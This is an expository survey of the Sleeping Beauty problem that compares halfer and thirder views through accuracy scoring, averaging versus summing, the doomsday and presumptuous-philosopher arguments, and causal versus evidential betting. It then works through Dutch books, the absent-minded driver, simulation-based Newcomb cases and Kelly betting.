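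If the first two credences are both *u*, the penalties are 6*u*² − 6*u* + 2 on Monday and 6*u*² on Tuesday. Raising *u* towards 1/2 lowers the first and raises the second, so no set of credences of this kind dominates another. The thirder's credences in the third row are therefore safe from dominance, as are those in the second row, which put heads at 3/8. Kim concludes that halving is irrational for someone who wants to minimize average inaccuracy, and that thirding is likely to be rational. The only exceptions are the halfers in the last row, who are certain that it is not Tuesday.

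A follower of Lewis can reject the Monday column. She thinks heads has a probability of 2/3 if it is Monday, so she would not weight the two Monday penalties equally. By her own credences, the expected penalty is 0.625 for the first row and 0.656 for the second. Double-halfers find it harder to answer Kim, because they agree that heads should have a credence of 1/2 on Monday.

For Kim's other result, suppose that Beauty wakes and uses her current credences to calculate her expected total inaccuracy, counting each tails penalty twice. The halfer expects a total of 1.0625 from her own credences but only 1 from the thirder's. The thirder expects 1.111 from her own but only 1.067 from credences of 1/5, 2/5 and 2/5. Each therefore expects another set of credences to be less inaccurate than her own, and Kim concludes that neither standard view is rational for someone who wants to minimize the total.

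Switching to the better set would not help, because someone who kept doing so would lower her credence in heads from 1/2 to 1/3, then to 1/5, 1/9 and so on towards 0. Each switch would double the weight of tails, even though her credences already reflected the earlier doubling. A Beauty who plans on Sunday starts from a probability of 1/2, doubles the weight of tails once and settles on 1/3. Kim's result is therefore a problem for agents who recalculate after waking, but not for those who keep to a Sunday policy.

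### Accuracy after the update

Schwarz asks how Beauty's beliefs should change between Sunday and her first awakening. He judges each possible change by how accurate she expects on Sunday that it would make her later beliefs. For an agent who never loses information, the best policy by this measure is a version of conditionalization that allows for the passage of time. Her new credence in a claim should equal her earlier credence that the claim would be true after the update, conditional on the evidence she would then have.

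This leads to a strange result for Beauty if she considers only the step from Sunday to Monday. On Sunday she is certain that she will next wake on Monday, so she should wake up certain that it is Monday, with a credence of 1/2 in heads. Schwarz calls this position steadfast halfing. Its credences are those in the last row of Kim's table, which do very well on Monday and very badly on Tuesday.

If the coin lands tails, Beauty will have the same beliefs on Monday and Tuesday. Schwarz proposes that when one update produces the same beliefs more than once, every instance should count equally. Suppose she knew in advance that the coin had landed tails. Being certain that it was Monday would give her a Brier penalty of 0 on Monday and 1 on Tuesday, for a total of 1. A credence of 1/2 in Monday would give her a penalty of 0.25 on each day, for a total of 0.5, so she should divide her credence evenly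 between the days.

Schwarz argues that this rule applies even if the coin lands heads and nobody interferes with Beauty's memory. If what is rational could depend on the toss, the best update on heads would make Beauty certain that the coin had landed heads, and she would be right only by luck. The possibility of a second awakening therefore has to affect her beliefs even if that awakening never happens.

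The remaining step is to weigh the two tails instances against the single heads instance. Schwarz averages the tails instances, which gives Beauty a credence of 1/2 in heads.

Schwarz uses Fred to defend averaging. Fred's copies remember everything he did, so his case involves no loss of information. If Fred sums over his copies, his credence in tails will rise from 1/2 to 2/3 overnight, and he knows this before he goes to sleep. This conflicts with the Reflection Principle, which requires a person's present credence to equal the credence they expect to have later. Elga recognized that thirding conflicts with Reflection and took the Sleeping Beauty problem as a counterexample to the principle. Schwarz thinks such a conflict should never arise for an ideally rational person who knows they are ideally rational.

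He also objects that summing leads to absurd comparisons between populations. If we count penalties, one person with terrible beliefs does better than a large enough crowd with excellent ones, because the crowd's small errors add up. If we count positive scores for accuracy, a large enough crowd with terrible beliefs does better than one person with excellent ones.

This is a good reason not to use total accuracy to decide how many believers there should be. It matters much less for Beauty, because her report doesn't affect how often she wakes. Adding a fixed amount to every penalty would change the totals for heads and tails by different amounts, but her best report would stay the same.

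### What the evidence supports

Schwarz nevertheless accepts that Beauty's evidence when she wakes supports heads only to degree 1/3. Her knowledge of the experiment supports the four combinations of coin and day equally, and being awake rules out heads-and-Tuesday. He reaches the same figure by an argument much like Elga's.

On Schwarz's view, then, Beauty should have a credence of 1/2 in something her evidence supports to degree 1/3. He accepts the mismatch because he thinks rational beliefs depend on earlier beliefs as well as present evidence. He suspects that much of the dispute arises because most arguments for 1/3 concern what Beauty's evidence supports, whereas the standard argument for 1/2 concerns how her beliefs should change.

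A variant by the philosopher Cian Dorr separates the two questions. Beauty wakes on both days whichever way the coin lands, and a drug makes her forget Monday. If the coin lands heads, the drug is weaker, and her memories return a minute after she wakes on Tuesday. At first, all four combinations of coin and day are equally likely. If a minute passes and no memories return, she can rule out heads-and-Tuesday, so her credence in heads becomes 1/3. Thirders say she is now in the same position as the original Beauty.

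Schwarz agrees that the evidence about the coin is the same, but he recommends 1/3 in Dorr's case and 1/2 in the original. In Dorr's case, Beauty's first beliefs on waking occur twice whichever way the coin lands, so averaging gives heads and tails awakenings the same weight. Accepting his answer requires thinking that the number of times a belief occurs can matter even when it doesn't affect the evidence.

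### Repairing the average

Ackermans doubts that averaging can support this answer. The first objection, already described, is that Schwarz's average depends on when the researchers give Beauty the drug. Averaging only over awakenings that she cannot tell apart removes this dependence.

The repair has the same rationale that Kierland and Monton gave for averaging, which is that when Beauty wakes, she should care only about the accuracy of her present beliefs.

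Ackermans notes that this reason fits badly with a plan made on Sunday. Looking ahead, Beauty is just as likely to have the one heads awakening as to have both tails awakenings, and she will spend as long in each, so it is hard to see why an error on tails should count half as much as an error on heads. If Beauty wants to plan for accurate beliefs, she seems to have more reason to sum.

Dreams cause another problem for the repaired average. If Beauty has the lucid dreams described earlier, it gives heads a credence of 1/2 during the dream, which falls to 1/3 when she is woken. If she doesn't dream, it gives 1/2 on waking. So under this average, a dream that tells her nothing about the coin changes what she should believe about it on waking.

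A defender of averaging could reply that what matters is the number of instances, and that dreams add instances. Or they could say, as Schwarz does, that the rule is for people who cannot be ideally rational because they may lose information. Ackermans answers that Beauty's dreaming credences look ideally rational, and that she forgets nothing between dreaming and waking. A Beauty who doesn't dream can still work out what she would have believed if she had, so it is unclear why she shouldn't believe it.

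The repaired rule also gives the compromise of about 0.42 if Beauty cares equally about her beliefs before and after she learns that it is Monday. This calculation counts Monday twice and Tuesday only once, but Ackermans argues that adding a second Tuesday report would change nothing. By then Beauty has noticed that nobody told her it was Monday, so she knows that it is Tuesday and incurs no penalty.

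Summing avoids all these difficulties. A separate report on Wednesday adds its own penalty without affecting the others, and Beauty's waking credence is 1/3 with or without dreams. Ackermans leaves open whether someone will find a better defence of Lewis's view.

### Summing in very large universes

Summing does less well in cases with huge numbers of duplicates. The best-known case is Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher, who is almost certain that the more populous of two equally supported universes is the real one. In Armstrong's version, the small universe contains one such philosopher and the large one contains 10²⁴.

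If the philosophers sum their penalties, the large universe has 10²⁴ times as much weight as the small one, so their best report for the small universe is about 10⁻²⁴. Suppose the physicists then do an experiment whose result is a billion times as likely if the universe is small. The philosophers' best report for the small universe rises only to about 10⁻¹⁵. If they had averaged instead, they would have started at 1/2 and would now be almost certain that the universe is small.

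The credences depend on the number of philosophers with the same evidence. Armstrong points out that if each universe contains exactly one presumptuous philosopher, each theory keeps a credence of 1/2, however many other observers there are.

Kierland and Monton describe a case in which the effect keeps growing. On one hypothesis, the world splits into a billion duplicates every second, and so does each duplicate. Suppose someone starts with a credence of 10⁻³⁰ in this hypothesis. If it were true, there would be 10²⁷ copies of them after three seconds, and summing gives a best report of about 0.001. The passing of one more second is enough to raise the best report to about 0.999999, because there would then be 10³⁶ copies.

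One version of many-worlds quantum mechanics has the structure this hypothesis describes, so the hypothesis is not pure fantasy. Frank Arntzenius, who accepts 1/3 in the duplication case, told Kierland and Monton that his credence in such a hypothesis was 0, which no number of copies can raise. Kierland and Monton think this is too stubborn, because if God came to earth and told everyone that the world was splitting, we would want to be able to believe it.

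In *Immortal Beauty*, Jäger (2021) draws another surprising conclusion from the thirder view, that the agent in a case modelled on Sleeping Beauty should be confident that she will be reincarnated.

Summing only over awakenings of the same person, as Kierland and Monton allow, avoids some of these results. The copies in the splitting worlds are different people, so they would not add weight to the hypothesis. But Bostrom's Beauty is a single person with a million extra awakenings on tails, so summing still makes her almost certain that a fair coin landed tails.

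### Averaging and the doomsday argument

Averaging has the opposite tendency once people know their place in the birth order. In the earlier example, 1,000 people will ever live if humanity is saved and 100 if it is not, and each outcome has probability 1/2. Suppose you learn that you are the sixtieth person ever born.

If you average over everyone who ever lives, your penalty counts for 1/1,000 of the average if humanity is saved and 1/100 if it is not. Your best report for early extinction is therefore

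(1/2 × 1/100) / (1/2 × 1/100 + 1/2 × 1/1,000) = 10/11,

or about 0.91. This is the doomsday argument, and the only new evidence behind it is your birth rank. If you sum instead, the best report stays at 1/2, because each world has exactly one sixtieth person.

Averaging only over people who know that they are sixtieth also gives 1/2, so the doomsday argument depends on including people whose evidence differs from yours. Lewis's answer is a small version of the doomsday argument, because Beauty becomes more confident that she will not be woken again when she learns that it is Monday. Averagers who reject both conclusions can leave out people with different evidence, but they then face the problems with coloured pyjamas and pairs of coins again.

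Schwarz has an example in which averaging and summing both go wrong within a single life. A fair coin tossed tonight will decide whether you die soon after waking tomorrow (heads) or live 10,000 more days (tails). If you average your scores over all your remaining days, tomorrow's report counts for only 1/10,000 of the average on tails, because from the second day you know that you have survived. Your best report for heads tomorrow morning is therefore about 0.9999.

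Suppose you will forget that heads would have killed you, so your credence stays the same throughout your life. If you sum over all your days, the best report for heads is about 0.0001. Schwarz finds both answers implausible and averages only over the immediate results of a single update. He admits that he has no fully general rule for which later beliefs should count.

### What the duplicates want

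Armstrong treats the presumptuous philosopher and the doomsday argument as questions about what people value. Philosophers who add up everyone's winnings bet on the large universe at extreme odds, while psychologically selfish ones bet at even odds. Armstrong thinks the extreme bets are no stranger than any other bet in which an expected utility maximizer accepts a tiny chance of an enormous gain.

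If a universe contains both altruistic and selfish philosophers, the altruists can't treat the selfish philosophers' bets as linked to their own, because the two groups want different things and would decide differently even if they all believed their decisions were linked. An altruist's odds therefore depend on how many other altruists there are.

The doomsday argument likewise comes to describe the preferences of people who care about average welfare. With populations of 1,000 and 100, the coupon on the unrelated event was worth 5.5 times as much to them as the coupon on humanity's survival. If survival meant a population of a million, the coupon on the unrelated event would be worth about 5,000 times as much, although they would still assign survival a probability of 1/2. Armstrong attributes this to a quirk of their preferences rather than a fear of doom.

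The same reasoning applies to penalties for inaccuracy. If philosophers sum their penalties, they treat an error made by 10²⁴ people as 10²⁴ times as bad as the same error made by one. It then makes sense for them to guard against being wrong in the large universe, and their extreme report looks less presumptuous. But this does not help a philosopher who does not care about anyone else's accuracy and only wants to know which universe is real.

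## Deciding after duplication: bets, double counting and conflicts with the plan

If Beauty made a plan on Sunday, she only has to carry it out when she wakes. If she made no plan, or does not feel bound by one, she has to decide when she wakes, using a credence of 1/2 or 1/3 in heads. That credence alone does not settle what she should do. If the coin landed tails, she faces the same decision twice and will make it the same way both times, so she also needs to decide whether to count the result of her decision at the other awakening.

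A causal decision theorist counts only the payoff from her current awakening, because her choice now doesn't affect what she does at the other one. An evidential decision theorist counts the payoffs from both, because her choice now shows what she chooses at the other one.

### Four prices for one coupon

Suppose Beauty can buy a coupon for £*x* at every awakening, each coupon pays £1 on tails, and she gives all her winnings to one cause. On Sunday she would have set a maximum price of £2/3.

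A causal Beauty compares buying now with not buying now. On tails, the other purchase adds the same amount to the total either way, so it cancels. She expects to lose *x* on heads and gain 1 − *x* on tails. An evidential Beauty expects to lose *x* on heads and gain 2(1 − *x*) on tails. Combining each way of deciding with each of the two possible credences gives four prices.

| Beauty on waking | Expected gain from buying | Highest price |
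|---|---|---|
| Causal halfer | 1/2 × (−*x*) + 1/2 × (1 − *x*) = 1/2 − *x* | £1/2 |
| Causal thirder | 1/3 × (−*x*) + 2/3 × (1 − *x*) = 2/3 − *x* | £2/3 |
| Evidential halfer | 1/2 × (−*x*) + 1/2 × 2(1 − *x*) = 1 − 3*x*/2 | £2/3 |
| Evidential thirder | 1/3 × (−*x*) + 2/3 × 2(1 − *x*) = 4/3 − 5*x*/3 | £4/5 |

The causal thirder and the evidential halfer do what the Sunday plan requires. The causal halfer refuses the coupon at 60p, although buying at that price would earn the cause 10p on average. The evidential thirder buys at 75p because she expects the cause to gain about 8p, but the expected result calculated on Sunday is a loss of 12.5p.

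Someone who watches Beauty buy at every price up to £2/3 therefore can't tell whether her credence in heads is 1/3 or 1/2. She could even be following her Sunday plan with no view about the coin when she wakes. Armstrong concludes that neither her credence nor her decision theory can be deduced from her actions alone. He adds that how much responsibility she takes for a joint decision matters too. An evidential thirder who credits herself with only half of the two linked purchases would count a gain of 1 − *x* on tails, and her limit would also be £2/3.

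### Counting the duplicates twice

The evidential thirder pays too much because she counts the second awakening twice. Tails starts with a probability of 1/2. As a thirder, she doubles its weight because it contains two awakenings, and as an evidential decision theorist, she doubles it again because it contains two purchases. Tails then has four times the weight of heads, so she will pay up to 4/5.

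The error grows with the number of duplicates. With *n* awakenings on tails, the Sunday limit is *n*/(*n* + 1) and the evidential thirder's is *n*²/(*n*² + 1). For ten awakenings, these are about 91p and 99p. At a price of 95p, the evidential thirder expects buying to gain the cause 37p, but a policy of buying at that price loses it 22.5p on average.

Double counting can also happen when the number of duplicates is fixed. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* discusses an example from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. An agent has a credence of 1/2 in a mathematical claim and checks it on a calculator that is right 99% of the time. The calculator outputs "true", so the agent's credence should now be 0.99. It would then seem reckless to risk $1,000 on the claim to win $1.

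Suppose, though, that there are 100 duplicates with a calculator each, that 99 of the calculators are right, and that the agent cares about everyone's winnings. If the claim is true, 99 duplicates see "true" and take the bet. If it is false, only one does. An evidential decision theorist with a credence of 0.99 expects a total gain of

0.99 × 99 × $1 − 0.01 × 1 × $1,000 = $88.01.

Before anyone used a calculator, the same policy had an expected value of 1/2 × $99 − 1/2 × $1,000, or −$450.50. The calculator's reliability counted twice, first by raising the agent's credence to 0.99 and then through the number of people betting.

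Christiano's remedy is to stop updating. An evidential decision theorist who keeps the original credence of 1/2 and counts the linked bets expects to lose $450.50, so she declines. A causal decision theorist can use the updated credence because she counts only her own bet. Her expected payoff is 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000 = −$9.01, so she declines too.

### The absent-minded driver

Nothing Beauty does affects how many times she wakes. In a harder problem, published by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein in 1997, the agent's choice affects whether there is a second decision. A man in a bar is planning his drive home along a motorway with two exits. The first leads to a dangerous area, worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed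 the other.

If he can't randomize, the best plan is to keep driving, which is worth 1, because turning off whenever he sees an exit would always take him to the dangerous area. But when he reaches an exit, he knows that his plan takes him past both, so he thinks this one is equally likely to be the first or the second. Turning off then seems to be worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2. If he reasons this way, he will turn off at the first exit and get 0.

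He does better if he can toss a suitable coin. If he continues with probability *p* at each exit, he gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reaches the motel with probability *p*², so the plan is worth

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

This is largest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

The conflict remains, however. Under this plan he always reaches the first exit, and he reaches the second two times in three. Weighting the exits by how often he visits them gives a credence of 3/5 in the first and 2/5 in the second. He now reconsiders what *p* should be. From the first exit a plan is worth 4*p* − 3*p*², and from the second it is worth 4(1 − *p*) + *p* = 4 − 3*p*. He therefore wants to maximize

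3/5 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3*p*).

The best value is now 1/3. By this calculation, switching from 2/3 to 1/3 raises his expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8.

If he did switch, he would reach the second exit less often, his credences would change, and he would want a different probability again. The process settles only at *p* = 4/9. A driver who continues with that probability earns 32/27 on average, or about 1.19, less than the 4/3 he would have earned by keeping to his plan.

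Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in the same year that the driver at an exit controls only what he does at that exit. He should treat his behaviour at the other one as given. Suppose he expects to continue there with probability 2/3. If he continues now and this is the first exit, he has a 1/3 chance of getting home and a 2/3 chance of the motel, worth 2 in total. If it is the second, he gets 1. The two options are then worth

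- continue: 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6
- turn off: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6

The driver has nothing to gain by departing from the plan. The only stable probability of continuing is 2/3, because he would prefer to drive on if he expected to continue with a lower probability, and to turn off if he expected a higher one.

The driver who wants to switch reasons like an evidential thirder, in the terms used for Beauty. His credences already give extra weight to the drives with two decisions, and he also assumes that a change of mind would take effect at both exits. Aumann, Hart and Perry keep these credences but drop the assumption, which makes their driver a causal thirder. A causal halfer would divide each drive's probability evenly among the exits reached on it, giving 2/3 to the first exit and 1/3 to the second. Continuing would then be worth 5/3 and turning off 4/3, so he would abandon the plan.

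A stable policy isn't always the best plan. With the payoffs changed to 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for the motel, the driver should keep driving at both exits. But a driver who expects to turn off at every exit is sure that this is the first, and thinks that if he drove on he would turn off at the next one and get 0. He therefore prefers to turn off now and get 1, so this worse policy is stable too. He needs his plan from the bar to know which of the two stable policies he is following.

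### Bets that lose either way

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one at a time because each looks favourable, but that together guarantee a loss. Whether halfers or thirders are open to one depends on which decision theory they follow, so a Dutch book against either group is not by itself evidence against their credence.

Briggs stresses that the agent must be willing to accept the bets even when she knows how the bookmaker will offer them. Anyone can lose money to a bookmaker who sells bets on rain only when he knows it will stay dry. This condition rules out a simple argument that Joseph Halpern proposed against thirders. On Sunday, Beauty takes a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. On Monday, she takes another that loses $20 on heads and wins $10 on tails, which breaks even at a credence of 1/3. She loses $5 either way. But if she knows the bookmaker comes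 only on Monday, she can infer the day from his arrival, so her credence in heads returns to 1/2 and she declines the second bet. If he also comes on Tuesday, she wins the second bet twice on tails and ends up $5 ahead.

Christopher Hitchcock's 2004 solution is to put the bookmaker to sleep as well. The bookmaker wakes when Beauty wakes and forgets what she forgets, so he must offer the same bet every time. The table shows Hitchcock's bets and a second set from Briggs. Each bet breaks even for the Beauty it is meant to exploit, so adding a few cents to every payoff will make her accept.

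| | Hitchcock: heads | Hitchcock: tails | Briggs: heads | Briggs: tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | −$15 | +$15 | +$15 | −$15 |
| Monday | +$10 | −$10 | −$20 | +$5 |
| Tuesday | no bet | −$10 | no bet | +$5 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 | −$5 | −$5 |

Hitchcock's bets guarantee a loss for the causal halfer, who accepts the bet on waking because she sees an even chance of winning or losing $10. The evidential halfer declines it because she counts a loss of $20 on tails and so expects to lose $5, as Frank Arntzenius had already pointed out in 2002. Briggs's bets guarantee a loss for the evidential thirder, who accepts the bet on waking because she expects 1/3 × (−$20) + 2/3 × $10 = $0 from it. A causal thirder counts a gain of only $5 on tails, expects to lose $3.33, and declines.

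*Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* compares the causal halfer's trouble to a prisoner's dilemma between two people who each have a box. Your expected payoff is higher if you open your box, whatever the other person does. But if you both open your boxes, each of you has an even chance of getting $60 or paying $80, an average loss of $10, while you would both break even by leaving them shut. If the other person is your clone, evidential decision theorists leave the box shut and causal decision theorists open it.

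Briggs also proves that causal thirders and evidential halfers are safe from Dutch books of this kind. When they wake, both accept a bet exactly when its payoffs, weighted by the probability of each world and the number of awakenings in it, add up to more than zero. An ordinary bettor who bets once, with a credence of 1/2 in heads and double stakes on tails, would accept the same bets. A sure loss for Beauty would therefore be a sure loss for that bettor too, but Paul Teller proved in 1973 that no one can make a Dutch book against a bettor who updates by conditionalization.

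The proof explicitly assumes that Beauty is certain she bets the same way at awakenings she can't tell apart, that her decision to bet is no evidence about the coin, and that betting brings no gains or losses besides the stated payoffs.

In 2008, Kai Draper and Joel Pust described a separate problem for followers of Lewis, whose credence in heads rises to 2/3 when they learn that it is Monday. Suppose Beauty takes Hitchcock's Sunday bet and then, once she knows that it is Monday, takes a second bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $20 on tails. At a credence of 2/3, the second bet breaks even on average, but the two bets together lose $5 whether the coin lands heads or tails. The bookmaker needs no secret information, and Beauty can't avoid the loss by changing her decision theory, because she makes the Monday bet only once. *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* treats this as a reason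 to prefer the double-halfer's answer.

All these arguments add up the results of bets Beauty makes at different times. Armstrong objects that they leave out how much the awakenings care about one another. If Beauty on Monday doesn't care what Sunday's Beauty won or what Tuesday's will lose, nobody bears the total loss. The arguments work against a Beauty who adds up her winnings, as the Beauty with a cause does, but not against one who is selfish at each awakening.

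### A book against evidential halfers

Briggs's proof also requires that Beauty have the same information every time she wakes. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, drops this requirement and finds a Dutch book that also works against the evidential halfer.

Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she remembers nothing of Monday. Two fair coins determine the colour of her room each day. The first makes Monday's room white or black. The second makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite colour to Monday's.

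Before the experiment, she can take a bet that wins 22 if the second coin comes up "grey" and loses 20 if it comes up "opposite". Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can take a bet that loses 24 on "grey" and wins 9 on "opposite". On "grey" she makes the waking bet once, so her total is 22 − 24 = −2. On "opposite" she makes it twice, so her total is −20 + 18 = −2.

The bet before the experiment is favourable. Suppose she then wakes in a white room. Three possibilities remain: it is Monday and Tuesday will be grey, it is Monday and Tuesday will be black, or it is Tuesday and Monday was black. Each of these worlds contains two awakenings, exactly one of them in a white room, so halfers and thirders agree on a credence of 1/3 in each. "Opposite" therefore has a credence of 2/3.

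A causal decision theorist expects 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2 and declines. An evidential decision theorist reasons that white and black play identical parts in the experiment, so if she accepts in a white room, she would also accept in a black one. She therefore counts both wins on "opposite" and expects 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4. She accepts, which guarantees her loss. Before the experiment, she would have valued the policy of accepting the waking bet at 1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24 = −3.

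She goes wrong because being in a white room rules out the world with a black Monday and a grey Tuesday, where she would lose 24 by accepting in the black room. She therefore leaves that loss out of her calculation while still counting the black room's wins.

Conitzer says that, from a causal thirder's point of view, an evidential halfer normally makes two mistakes that cancel out. She gives too little credence to worlds with several awakenings and counts her act too often in those worlds. Here her credence is right, so nothing offsets the second mistake.

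An evidential decision theorist could avoid the Dutch book by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer finds this hard to believe, because if we see someone treat a person on their left kindly, we expect them to be kind to people on their right. For the denial to work in general, Beauty would have to ignore the link between her choices even after a brain scan showed that the colour of a room has no influence on her decisions. The Dutch book also still works if she is only 99% sure that she would choose alike in both rooms.

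The sure loss doesn't depend on memory loss either. Conitzer replaces the white and black awakenings with two similar women who share a bank account, and the same bets are certain to lose them money. He admits that a sure loss for two people is weaker evidence of irrationality than a sure loss for one. But the women want the same thing, unlike the players in a prisoner's dilemma, who can each act rationally and both end up worse off because their goals differ.

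A Beauty who chooses one policy in advance for white and black rooms together is safe, because she sees the expected loss of 3.

### When reasoning on waking recovers the plan

The causal thirder has succeeded in every case so far, except for the driver's bad stable policy. Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, shows how general this success is.

He was responding to a game by James Shaw in which thirders seem to do worse than halfers. Beauty wakes once on heads and four times on tails, and presses Left or Right each time. Always pressing Left would earn her $250 on average, but a causal thirder always presses Right and earns $200. Shaw took this to count against thirding. Conitzer's answer is a game with no coin at all, so that there is no credence in heads to dispute. Beauty wakes three times and is paid according to how often she presses Right:

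| Times she presses Right | Payment |
|---|---|
| 0 | $200 |
| 1 | $300 |
| 2 | $0 |
| 3 | $100 |

Suppose Beauty is sure that she presses the same button on all three days. If she presses Left on the other two days, pressing Right now raises the payment from $200 to $300. If she presses Right on the other two, pressing Right now raises it from $0 to $100. Right seems better in either case, so a Beauty who follows causal decision theory presses it every time and gets $100, instead of the $200 she would get by pressing Left every time. Nothing is wrong with her credences, so an agent can do poorly even when her credences are right.

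Conitzer then looks for games in which this can't happen. He calls a game additive if Beauty's choices affect neither how often she wakes nor what she later knows, and if the effect of each choice on her total payment doesn't depend on her other choices. Buying coupons is additive. In every additive game, a causal thirder gets the highest expected total payment any plan could give her, but in some of them a causal halfer doesn't.

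The proof uses the fact that a thirder weights each awakening by the probability of its world. So when she picks the best act for her current awakening, she maximizes the same sum, up to a constant factor, that a planner would maximize for all the awakenings. Unlike Briggs's result, this one covers Beauties who see different colours on different days.

Outside additive games, causal reasoning on waking is still compatible with the best plan if Beauty can randomize, but it doesn't lead her to that plan. In the three-day game, her best plan is to press Right with a probability of about 0.146 each day, which earns about $221 on average. If she expects to do that on the other two days, Left and Right are worth the same to her today, so she has no reason to deviate. But she also has no reason to deviate from always pressing Right if she expects to press Right on the other two days.

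Piccione and Rubinstein proved this compatibility for any problem in which only the choices of exact copies depend on the agent's policy. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask whether it extends to problems with predictors and people who merely resemble the agent. They treat a prediction as a simulation and have the agent consider that it may be the simulated one.

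In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theorists normally take both the $1,000 and the opaque box that may hold $1 million. But suppose you have a credence of 1/2 that you are a simulation whose choice determines whether the predictor puts the million in. Taking only the opaque box then gains $1,000,000 with probability 1/2 and loses $1,000 with probability 1/2, for an average gain of $499,500.

The choice between halfing and thirding matters when a predictor is 75% accurate. Cooper and colleagues model this predictor as tossing a coin. On heads, it decides at random whether to fill the box. On tails, it simulates you and predicts your choice correctly. You therefore decide once on heads and twice on tails, just as Beauty wakes once on heads and twice on tails. A thirder assigns credence 1/3 to being the simulation, and a halfer assigns 1/4.

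With $1,000 in the transparent box, the causal thirder and the causal halfer would both take one box. With $400,000 in it, the better policy in advance is to take one box, which is worth $750,000 on average, compared with $650,000 for taking both boxes. The causal thirder follows this policy, because 1/3 × $1,000,000 is more than 2/3 × $400,000, but the causal halfer takes both boxes, because 1/4 × $1,000,000 is less than 3/4 × $400,000.

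The method can also handle looser resemblances. In one example, Dorothea's twin Theodora tends to choose as she does, but less decisively. Theodora behaves like someone who simulates Dorothea three times, then copies the majority's choice with probability 5/6 and otherwise does the opposite. Theodora chooses twice, with three simulations each time, so there are six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, and Dorothea's credence that she is real should be 1/7.

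Cooper and colleagues extend this to any case in which the other party's behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's policy, even if no fixed number of simulations would reproduce that behaviour. In these cases, a causal decision theorist with suitable credences could follow any of the best policies. If the other party's behaviour can jump as the policy changes, then in some cases no reasonable theory of self-locating belief makes causal reasoning compatible with the best policy.

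It is odd for Dorothea to believe that she probably exists only in her sister's deliberations, when her only evidence is that Theodora resembles her. Credences chosen this way reproduce a plan that the agent could have worked out directly.

### A defence of the double count

Anthony DiGiovanni argues in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* that an evidential decision theorist can still update as a thirder does, despite Briggs's bets. If Beauty can bind herself on Sunday, she has nothing to update on yet, so she sees that the bets lose money together and commits to refusing the one offered on waking. If she can't bind herself, she later thinks tails is likely and knows that her choice settles two bets. DiGiovanni sees no reason for her to ignore either consideration.

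He considers the complaint that someone who commits herself isn't really using her thirder credence. He replies that decision theory ranks only the acts available to an agent, and once she has committed herself, she can no longer accept the bet.

This reply is less convincing when Beauty has a Sunday self but no means of commitment. On Sunday, the waking bet in Briggs's Dutch book has an expected value of 1/2 × (−$20) + 1/2 × $10 = −$5, so she would pay up to $5 to stop herself from taking a bet she knows she will later think is fair. DiGiovanni accepts this conflict. He thinks people who insist on acting as they would have chosen beforehand are relying on a basic principle of their own, which the Dutch book illustrates but doesn't support.

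He also argues that refusing to update gives no general protection. Conitzer's coloured rooms are one example, and DiGiovanni adds another, in which duplicates have the same evidence but might not act alike. Ten people stand in separate cubicles. If a coin lands heads, God puts a red jacket on one of them at random, and if it lands tails, on all ten. Everyone in a red jacket can take a bet that, for example, wins $5 on heads and loses $1 on tails.

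You find that you have a red jacket. If you keep your credence in heads at 1/2, because someone was bound to have one either way, and count only your own money, you expect to gain $2 by betting. But before the toss, the policy of betting gave you a 1/20 chance (1/2 × 1/10) of winning $5 and a 1/2 chance of losing $1, for an expected loss of 25 cents. Someone who refuses to update relies on the linked bets to give tails its extra weight, and that weight is missing if the others might choose differently or their losses don't matter to you. In this case, updating lowers your credence in heads to 1/11, so you decline the bet.

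DiGiovanni objects more broadly that tying credences to decision theory makes them depend on the wrong things. Most people are unsure whether causal or evidential decision theory is right, and how much they care about their duplicates varies. On the view he opposes, they would have to change their credence about a coin whenever they changed their mind about decision theory or about how much they care about their duplicates.

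DiGiovanni leaves aside the charge that evidential thirders will try to manage the news about themselves. Suppose Beauty has a 1% chance of winning a lottery and resolves that, if she wins, she will make 999 copies of herself in exactly her present state of mind. If she is a thirder and takes this resolution as given, her credence that she will win is now about 0.91. An evidential thirder would count this higher credence as a reason to make the resolution. DiGiovanni agrees that such behaviour is counterintuitive, but considers it no worse than other strange results that evidential decision theorists already accept.

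### Betting for growth

We have assumed so far that Beauty wants the highest expected total. Abramowitz (2025), in *The Sleeping Beauty Problem*, objects that this is a bad aim for someone who repeatedly bets her own savings. A gamble that adds 50% to your wealth on heads and subtracts 40% on tails has an average return of 5%. But one win and one loss leave you with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what you had, so if you keep betting all your money, you will almost certainly be ruined.

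In Abramowitz's version, Beauty may stake any fraction of her wealth at even odds, once on Sunday and again at each awakening. She doesn't know how much money she has, and the experiment repeats many times. If she maximized her expected wealth, she would stake everything every time and finish each experiment with either eight times her money or nothing.

Suppose instead that she wants to maximize long-run growth and stakes a fraction *b* of her wealth on tails whenever she wakes. Heads multiplies her wealth by 1 − *b*, and tails multiplies it by (1 + *b*)². One of each multiplies it by (1 − *b*)(1 + *b*)², which is largest at *b* = 1/3. She should stake a third of her wealth at each waking and nothing on Sunday, which makes her wealth grow by about 9% per experiment in the long run.

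Under the Kelly criterion, a rule for maximizing the growth of a bettor's money, someone betting at even odds stakes a fraction of their money equal to the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. A stake of 1/3 on tails therefore corresponds to a probability of 2/3 for tails and 1/3 for heads. Abramowitz concludes that a Beauty who bets by this rule, "Sleeping Kelly", is a thirder.

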